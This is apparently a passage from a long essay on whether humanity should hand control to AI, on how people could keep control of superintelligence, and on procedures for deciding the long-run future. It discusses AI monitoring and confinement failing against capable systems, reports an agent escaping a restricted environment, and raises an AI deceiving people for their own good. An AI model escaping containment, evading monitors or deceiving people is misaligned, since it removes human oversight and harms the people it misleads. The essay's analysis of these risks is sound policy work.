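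If enough people believe a handover is inevitable, they may help bring it about. A company that expects its rivals to let AI run everything has little reason to hold back. Its rivals can reason the same way, so a forecast of a handover is partly a description of what the companies themselves plan to do.

*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) proposes an alternative in which human institutions keep the leading role in world affairs, even if they have to change in ways that would seem alien today. Ball argues that when an AI takes a high-stakes action that affects bystanders, others should be able to trace it to a responsible person or organisation. He also argues that individuals should keep their autonomy, even if that means somewhat less security and growth. These are principles rather than a design, and Ball accepts that they are in tension. Like Hadshar, he warns that people can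 lose power while elections continue as usual. He writes in his own name, not for OpenAI.

### What the AI companies say

Mills reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also cites a slide from several years earlier, which came out during a lawsuit and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz doubts the slide had full corporate approval. Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

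Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". His earlier remarks are more mixed. Mills lists several, including a February 2026 statement that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. In 2024 Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they judged worth rewarding in humans. He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even when AI would make better decisions.

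These statements are compatible if the first group is about tasks and the last is about government, but distributing a society's resources is close to governing it. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh notes that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown expects a handoff. But Brown may expect a handoff without wanting one, and Mowshowitz finds that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements.

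A more practical doubt is about what Anthropic is building. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI systems that create their own successors, and that he doesn't expect Claude to do this safely without human supervision. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that he didn't say where the limits should be. It adds that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the company said in documents for its stock market launch that each version of Claude speeds up the development of the next.

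OpenAI's Altman called the gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea", and he and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They propose "evolving limits" on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and they say developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI sees the wish to empower people as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it.

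OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that, on average, the model's uncertainty about what comes next is equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options, so a lower score is better. This conveniently gives a single number for very different models. But 10,000 copies of a model have the same perplexity as one copy, even though they could do far more together.

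Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, observes that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since OpenAI says that it suspended training and testing of its strongest models in September because an agent had escaped from a restricted environment, and that the pause lost it ground to competitors. But limits that evolve can always be raised, and OpenAI profits when they are. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, says that organisations that bet on AI have prospered and that, whatever their original goal, they end up hastening AI's arrival and giving more of themselves to it.

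Other companies have said less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft promised a "humanist superintelligence" that would serve people. A company could hold either aim while automating almost any amount of work. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they talk about human control without changing their products, and critics make a similar complaint about Anthropic.

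Amodei and Altman therefore hold similar public positions. Both reject a handover but continue to build more capable AI, and neither has said exactly which decisions people must keep or what would make his company stop.

### Whether people could stay in charge of superintelligence

Mowshowitz dislikes handover but thinks every alternative except not building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. He says most AI companies know handover is unwanted, have no better plan, and hope wiser AIs will help them find one.

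The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed that people stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping trustworthy systems far enough ahead of untrustworthy ones to prevent the latter from becoming dangerous. He accepts that the world is not on course to achieve this and will quickly lose control if nothing changes. Mowshowitz replies that the plan would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak has no good way to set or enforce one.

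Monitoring alone may also not be enough, for technical reasons. AISI found that models are becoming harder to monitor, and Redwood Research and Alexander expect confinement to fail against sufficiently capable systems. A trustworthy AI could supervise a more powerful one, and that one could supervise the next, but people would then depend on a chain of judgements they could not check. By Kokotajlo's definition, they would have handed over trust while keeping the right to decide.

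Limits on capability look more promising, because people could stop at systems they can still supervise. The third stage of *AI 2040* works this way, and OpenAI's principles would too, if regulators set a real limit and refused to raise it without evidence. Making such a limit last is difficult. If an international agreement had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 74% chance of surviving for 10 years but only a 22% chance of surviving for 50.

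However, the option that Mowshowitz exempts faces the same difficulty. Governments that banned superintelligence would have to find the same hidden chips, stop the same secret projects and keep the same rivals in the agreement. A ban might be easier to enforce than a rising ceiling, because its limit would be fixed and inspectors could set it well below the danger level. But it would also mean giving up more of AI's benefits, which would increase the temptation to cheat. A planned handover is no more stable, since the agreement in *AI 2040* has to hold for about 11 years before any handover can happen.

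So his claim is too strong as a ranking of plans, because all of them, including the one he prefers, depend on cooperation that doesn't yet exist. He seems to be right on the narrower point that nobody has yet described in detail how people could permanently stay in charge of AI far more intelligent than they are. That is a good reason to treat a limit as a way to gain time and to keep looking for better arrangements while it holds. It is a weaker reason to hand over control, because the lack of a plan for controlling superintelligence matters only if someone builds it.

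Governments would also need to know how much control companies had already handed to AI. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated. Without such reports, a company could hand the most important decisions about future AI to its AI systems before anyone outside the company noticed.

### Handing over with a way back

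Much of the case against a handover would not apply if people could undo it. They could try AI government and return to human government if they disliked it. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* (2026) raises the possibility that the AIs would hand decisions back to people, and recommends against dismantling human institutions in the meantime. It also predicts that people would be busy after a handover.

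If people can regain control only through the AIs' goodwill, they are protected only if the AIs are good, which is when they need protection least. A stronger version would give the AIs a fixed term, after which their authority would lapse unless people renewed it. Something outside the AIs' control would have to enforce the deadline. For example, human soldiers might keep the weapons, or human engineers might keep the ability to turn off the data centres.

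Letting the public take back control conflicts with one of the main reasons for handing it over. *AI 2040* gives AI control of nuclear weapons so that no human can misuse them. If the public could take the weapons back, a president who claimed to speak for the public might be able to as well. Making the return slow and requiring broad agreement, such as two large majorities in many countries several years apart, could ease the conflict. A plotter could hardly arrange such majorities, though a population with lasting regrets could reach them. The process would be too slow to help in an emergency, and an AI that held all the weapons could still ignore the result.

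People would also gradually lose the ability to take back control. Those who learned to run ministries, courts and power grids before the handover would retire within about 40 years, and their successors might know the work only from watching AI do it. Ministers and parliaments could still meet to discuss the AI's decisions but have no practice in making their own.

Rapid growth would make this happen sooner. Alexander expects growth under the plan to reach 100% a year or more at times. At 100%, an economy doubles every year, so it would be about 1,000 times as large after a ten-year trial of AI government. Even officials who remembered everything would return to a world they had never governed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, even if no AI harms them. People who can't follow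 what is happening would struggle to judge whether to end the arrangement, and any AI they asked for advice might have an interest in the answer.

Some of this decay is avoidable. People could keep certain regions or departments under human management, and make officials govern without AI for a few weeks each year, as pilots practise flying by hand. They could also limit the speed of change so that human institutions had time to adapt. Each measure would make society poorer or slower than it could be, and would give an advantage to rivals who did without it. These measures would seem most wasteful if the AI governed well, because people would be making sacrifices every year to stay able to take back control when nobody wanted to.

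## Procedures for deciding the long-run future, and who has a say

If people keep control of AI, or can take it back, they still have to decide what to do with the future. They disagree about what makes a future good, and many of them may be wrong. Several writers have therefore proposed procedures for deciding instead of a specific goal. For each procedure, we can ask whose wishes it counts, what it would produce and how it could fail.

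### The long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then enters the long reflection, when people work out what they want before taking any step that could fix the future irreversibly, such as redesigning human biology. It sets about achieving its potential only after this reflection.

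Suggested lengths for the reflection run from a few centuries to millions of years. If the affectable universe shrinks at the rate Ord gives, about one reachable galaxy in 500,000 would move out of reach during 10,000 years of reflection. Even if value is proportional to the number of galaxies, a slightly better decision would make up for that loss.

Hanson argues in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021) that only a world government could enforce such a pause. Many small choices that push in the same direction often add up, within a few decades, to a change that is impractical to undo, as happened when the car reshaped cities. Preventing all such change for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing a nuclear war.

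Hanson also fears that the reflection would never end. People would grow used to a static society, and if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block the decision. If 50 groups all had to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing in any given century, all 50 would agree in only about one century in 200. The reflection would then last more than 19,000 years on average.

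In the discussion of Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a proposal nobody made. The reflection would delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or scattering humanity across the galaxy, and people could take even these during the reflection once they judged a particular step worth the risk. Ord wants the debate to continue through philosophy, politics and religion, as it has for thousands of years, without a formal structure.

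This answers the objection that the reflection would freeze society, but somebody would still have to spend centuries stopping every company and country from building superintelligence. *The Precipice* suggests that a bare minimum of binding international rules might be enough to keep humanity safe, but those rules would have to become more intrusive as superintelligence became cheaper to build.

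Dai doubts that lack of time is the main problem. Dai thinks humans are bad at philosophy, overconfident about it, preoccupied with status and easy to manipulate, so they need a long period of correcting themselves and may not succeed. Ord regards this correction as part of the same project, but Ord and Dai disagree about the order. Ord would make the world safe first, whereas Dai thinks a society this flawed could go permanently wrong early in the reflection, or end it too soon out of overconfidence.

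Both treat the moral progress of the past few thousand years as a reason for hope. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives reasons for caution. We would naturally think that values have improved, because the same history produced our own. Much of the progress also happened because the victims of injustice protested, went on strike and argued for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. The process that ended many past wrongs may therefore work badly on the ones that remain.

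MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a society on track for a near-best future, even if nobody in it yet knows what that future is. He compares it to high ground, which lost travellers should head for whatever their destination. Such a society would have little risk of catastrophe, many options still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The idea describes a starting point but doesn't specify how that society should choose its future. Some of the conditions conflict, since protecting the arrangement from anyone who might overturn it closes off some options.

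### Coherent extrapolated volition

A sufficiently capable AI might be able to predict what people would conclude after long reflection, without making them wait. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the first superintelligence should act on such a prediction. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his instructions but not get him the diamond he wants.

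Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured further together. An AI following this procedure would use detailed knowledge of people's minds to work out how their wishes would develop, and would act only where the resulting wishes agreed strongly enough.

Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI less confident in its extrapolation of a person's wishes. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone might become any of several different people. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would complain whether or not they got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today.

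Agreement here depends on how strongly people want something as well as how many want it, so it differs from a majority vote. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. If each person in the smaller group cared seven times as much as each person in the larger group, the smaller group would win by 7 to 6. But nobody knows how to compare the strength of different people's feelings, and the choice of units could decide the result.

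In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop, visibly to everyone and without doing harm.

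How often it would have to stop depends on whether people's values converge as they reflect. People today agree on many things, such as the value of health, but Forethought's essay points out that health is useful for almost any goal and that people have so far done little moral reflection. It compares them to two walkers who set out from the same place in directions 10 degrees apart. After 10 metres they are less than two metres apart, but after 100 miles they are more than 17 miles apart.

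Even two people who decided that only happiness mattered might disagree about which experiences were happiest and which kinds of brain or computer should have them. Unless there are moral truths they could discover through reflection, nothing obvious would lead them to agree.

Some critics reject the idea because they dispute its basic assumptions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) denies that different moralities rest on a shared human core. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) questions whether what people would want in some idealised state represents their values better than what they want now.

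These objections are strongest against using the procedure to plan a whole future, and matter less if it mainly serves as a veto. Yudkowsky is surely right that Fred, who comes from a hunter-gatherer society, would not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips. People with very different values could agree on many futures to avoid without agreeing on which is best.

*Position* (2026) warns that an AI following extrapolated wishes might deceive people for their own good if it concluded that an idealised humanity would approve. It proposes that AI keep to fixed constraints, including honesty, that no prediction about our wishes could override. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky considered his 2004 version of the idea obsolete almost at once, because it confused a process for an AI to start from with a description of a good place to live.

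### Whether developers should impose their own vision

Whoever built the first superintelligence might be able to choose any of these procedures, or none. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, accepts that a small group may have to act to prevent a catastrophe if the world can't organise itself in time. But he argues that the group must only end the immediate danger, and leave decisions about the long-run future to a process that allows for moral growth. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent. In his view, it should not matter who the developers are as long as they hand over these decisions properly.

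This standard is very hard to meet, because the choice of process affects the result. Even developers who favour no particular future would have to decide whether animals and AIs count, how to weigh strongly held wishes against widely shared ones, and when to stop deliberating. Soares is reassured that, as far as he knows, all serious alignment researchers want to avoid imposing their own views. But the researchers may not be the people in charge, and a leader who had promised to give up power might find reasons to keep it.

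Complete neutrality may not be desirable, since most people would probably want the developers to make a few things permanent, such as a ban on torture.

### Compromise through trade

People who never agree about values can still make deals. In moral trade, each side gives up something it cares about less for something it cares about more. In Forethought's example, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so Bob starts recycling and Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

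The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose two equally powerful parties divide the affectable universe. One wants only a good life for its members in the Milky Way, while the other values resources linearly and doesn't care where they are. If each took half of every galaxy, each would get 50% of what it wanted. If the first party took the whole Milky Way and the second took everything else, the first would get 100% of what it wanted and the second would get all but one galaxy in 20 billion.

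The same deal could work for a small minority. If the second party had only 1% of the power, treating every galaxy the same way would give the parties 99% and 1% of what they wanted. The trade would raise both to about 100%, though the stronger party might demand more in return once it realised how much the other stood to gain.

Trade helps much less when both parties value resources linearly and want different things. If one wants to fill the galaxies with blissful minds and the other with monuments to itself, every galaxy that goes to one is a complete loss to the other. Trade can still help if some use of the resources largely satisfies both. For example, if one party valued bliss and the other wisdom, they might create people who were both blissful and wise.

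| What the parties want | Half each | Best deal |
|---|---|---|
| One wants only the Milky Way, the other wants as many galaxies as possible | 50% and 50% | 100% and almost 100% |
| Both want as many galaxies as possible, for incompatible uses | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| The same, but a shared use is 80% as good for each | 50% and 50% | 80% and 80% |

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves that, under broad conditions, both sides can expect to gain more from a bargain if they first refine their understanding of their own values. For instance, two groups might both claim a moon until they realised that one wanted its metal and the other only wanted to preserve an ancient crater. The result assumes that reflection takes very little time or effort.

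According to Forethought's essay, conflicts over distant galaxies will probably become more common as people grow richer. Once people have everything they want nearby, they may still want things they can never have enough of, such as copies of themselves or a larger collection of galaxies than their neighbours. The essay's guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such roughly linear preferences as in the general population. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, about one in 100 of those competing for distant galaxies would be. Altruists could then expect to get about 1% of those galaxies, and trade with the other competitors would probably add little.

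Threats could do much more damage. Suppose two parties each control half of the galaxies, and the first considers a galaxy of suffering ten times as bad as a well-used one is good. The second, which doesn't care about suffering, threatens to fill a tenth of its galaxies, or 5% of the total, with misery unless the first hands over its share. To the first party, that misery would cancel out the value of 50% of all galaxies being used well, which is its entire share. It would do better to surrender nearly all its galaxies than to let the threat be carried out. A reputation for never giving in might deter such threats, but only from rivals who believed it.

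MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore think it is worth giving up a good deal to prevent threats, though they are unsure whether any legal system that could prevent them would be stable and acceptable to everyone. Under majority rule, a majority with no interest in digital minds could ban them, which would destroy most of what a minority valued and gain the majority almost nothing.

Trade can favour an early settlement. Many people today would probably be content with a secure and comfortable life, so a deal made now could satisfy them with few resources. If they became immensely rich first, they might bargain hard for galaxies. The long reflection favours a late settlement, when people understand more about what they are dividing.

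Early deals could also appeal to rivals who don't know who will win. If the United States and China each had a 50% chance of controlling everything, agreeing to split the future equally would give each the same expected share with no risk of getting nothing. Any party with diminishing returns to a larger share should prefer the split. In the discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), one reader worries that two powers expanding separately into space could fight, threaten each other or waste resources in a race. The reader would rather they jointly built one superintelligence aligned to "the good", which would need a procedure for deciding what "the good" means.

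### The law of space and the advantage of arriving first

The main law on dividing space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined. It forbids nations to appropriate the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, occupying it or any other means. It also makes governments responsible for what their companies do in space.

The treaty is unclear on whether a company may own what it extracts. A 2015 United States law lets American citizens own and sell resources they obtain from asteroids, and states that this is not a claim of sovereignty. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan later passed similar laws. The 1979 Moon Agreement treats such resources as the common heritage of mankind, but none of the leading space powers have ratified it.

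The distinction between owning ore and owning the asteroid it comes from is workable for small mines. It would mean little for a project like Armstrong and Sandberg's, which dismantles Mercury, because a company could take the whole planet as ore without claiming the planet itself. The treaty also has no agency to enforce it, and any country can leave with a year's notice.

A large enough lead could matter more than any of these rules. Forethought's *ForeWord* (2026), a newsletter, summarises a November podcast in which Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether the United States could shut its rivals out of space. SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is in service, and the planned Golden Dome missile defence would put interceptors in orbit. Rivals might respond by jamming or hacking American systems, firing lasers from the ground,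 or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the means to dominate space but not use them.

A 99% share of launches would not by itself give anyone 99% of space. A rival with the remaining 1% could launch a self-replicating machine, if such machines existed, and use material already in space to build more. To prevent this, the leader would have to intercept the machine or claim the best resources first. Parrack and Davidson discuss the advantages of an early start, including access to scarce orbital positions, practice with space robots, and the use of material already in space. They also consider how the American lead might affect a bargain with China, even if no race into space happens.

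A provisional division would leave more room to correct mistakes. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep humanity's options open. For example, countries could agree to share the solar system for 50 years and send nothing beyond it until they had negotiated again. This would work only if nobody gained enough power in that time to ignore the next negotiation.

### Who counts

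Dividing the affectable universe equally among the 8.3 billion people now alive would give each of them about 2.4 galaxies, but it would leave out everyone else the decision affects.

Future people can't take part in decisions about the long-run future. Trustees could speak for them, but someone would have to choose the trustees, and the trustees would disagree about whether creating more happy people is good. A modest alternative is to leave future generations as much freedom as possible to choose for themselves, which protects them without requiring us to guess what they will want.

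Yudkowsky's procedure extrapolates only the wishes of humans. It would protect animals only if people who knew more came to care about them, and factory farming shows how risky it is to rely on human goodwill. Including animals directly would require someone to decide how much weight to give a chicken's interests and what a chicken would want if it "knew more", and the second question may have no answer.

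AI systems raise the opposite difficulty, because they might take part too easily. If every mind had one vote, a company could create a majority at will by running enough copies of an AI. If it ran 83 billion copies, humans would have only 9% of the votes. Giving all the copies one shared vote would prevent this, but it would be unjust if each copy had its own life and interests.

Pope Leo XIV opposed legal status for AI in remarks to scientists on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic World News, he warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. The concern about responsibility is serious because a company could blame its AI for harm the company caused. It counts most against making AI systems liable in place of their makers, or letting them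 govern. A law against cruelty to AIs that can suffer need not do either, just as animal cruelty laws don't make animals responsible for anything.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Powerful beings elsewhere might also deserve consideration. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) argues that humanity is probably not alone in existence, since the universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, we may be living in a simulation, or there may be a god. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences prevail at the largest scale, who might include advanced civilisations, superintelligences or whoever runs the simulation.

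Members of the host might share norms, as people and countries do. They could arrive at these norms through contact, or by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own. Bostrom thinks we would have moral and prudential reasons to respect such norms. The moral reasons resemble those of a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment where everyone else wants the window open. The passenger should respect their wishes, even if strong enough to close it. The prudential reason is that the host might treat us according to how we behave.

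Bostrom concludes that we should build any superintelligence to be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates with others and is willing to compromise on its own values. We also should not assume that the host uses our favourite voting rule, since it might give one vote to each person, each civilisation or each joule of energy.

Bostrom thinks human values might make us fairly easy neighbours, because most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of 100. An AI with an insatiable appetite for resources might be a worse neighbour, which may give the host a reason to want us to solve alignment. He also suggests that the host would dislike delays that made it much more likely that we would never build superintelligence, so a leading developer's six-month pause would worry it less than a worldwide ban that might become permanent.

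This reasoning depends on five assumptions. Other advanced civilisations must exist, care about what happens here, and agree enough with one another. Their preferences must give us a reason to act, and we or our AI must be able to discover them. If each assumption had a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about 17%.

The last condition causes the most trouble in practice. Some civilisations might want us to build superintelligence, while others might want young planets left alone or new competitors kept out of space. If we can't tell which of these the host favours, it gives us little reason to choose one course over another. If the strongest civilisation imposed its wishes on the rest, obeying it might be prudent, but its power would not give it moral authority.

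Bostrom accepts that we know little about what cosmic norms require. One response he considers is to keep resources in reserve until we know more. Doing so is sensible whether or not there is a cosmic host, but it is in some tension with his suggestion that the host might want superintelligence soon.

### What people say they want

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry. The statement doesn't specify whose support is needed or how large a majority would count as strong.

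The signatures show that many people care, but they don't measure what the average person thinks. To find that out, the institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until they had proved it safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% includes both people who would accept a safe superintelligence and people who would reject any, so it doesn't show that most Americans want a permanent ban.

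The wording of a survey question matters a good deal. In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The question covers chatbots and customer service as well as superintelligence, so the answers provide little evidence about who people think should control the future.

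In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, which studies how people's moral concern expands, 69% of American adults supported a ban on developing sentient AI, but 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI if it existed. Many people may therefore want to avoid creating a new group with a claim on the future, while a sizeable minority would accept that claim once the group existed. Opinions may have changed since 2023 because AI has advanced so much.

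The three surveys cover only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. Their questions are also about AI, not about how to divide the galaxies or how long humanity should deliberate first, which most respondents have probably never considered. A poll on those two questions today would mostly record first reactions. An informed answer would require something closer to a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people from many countries hear evidence and argue before they vote.
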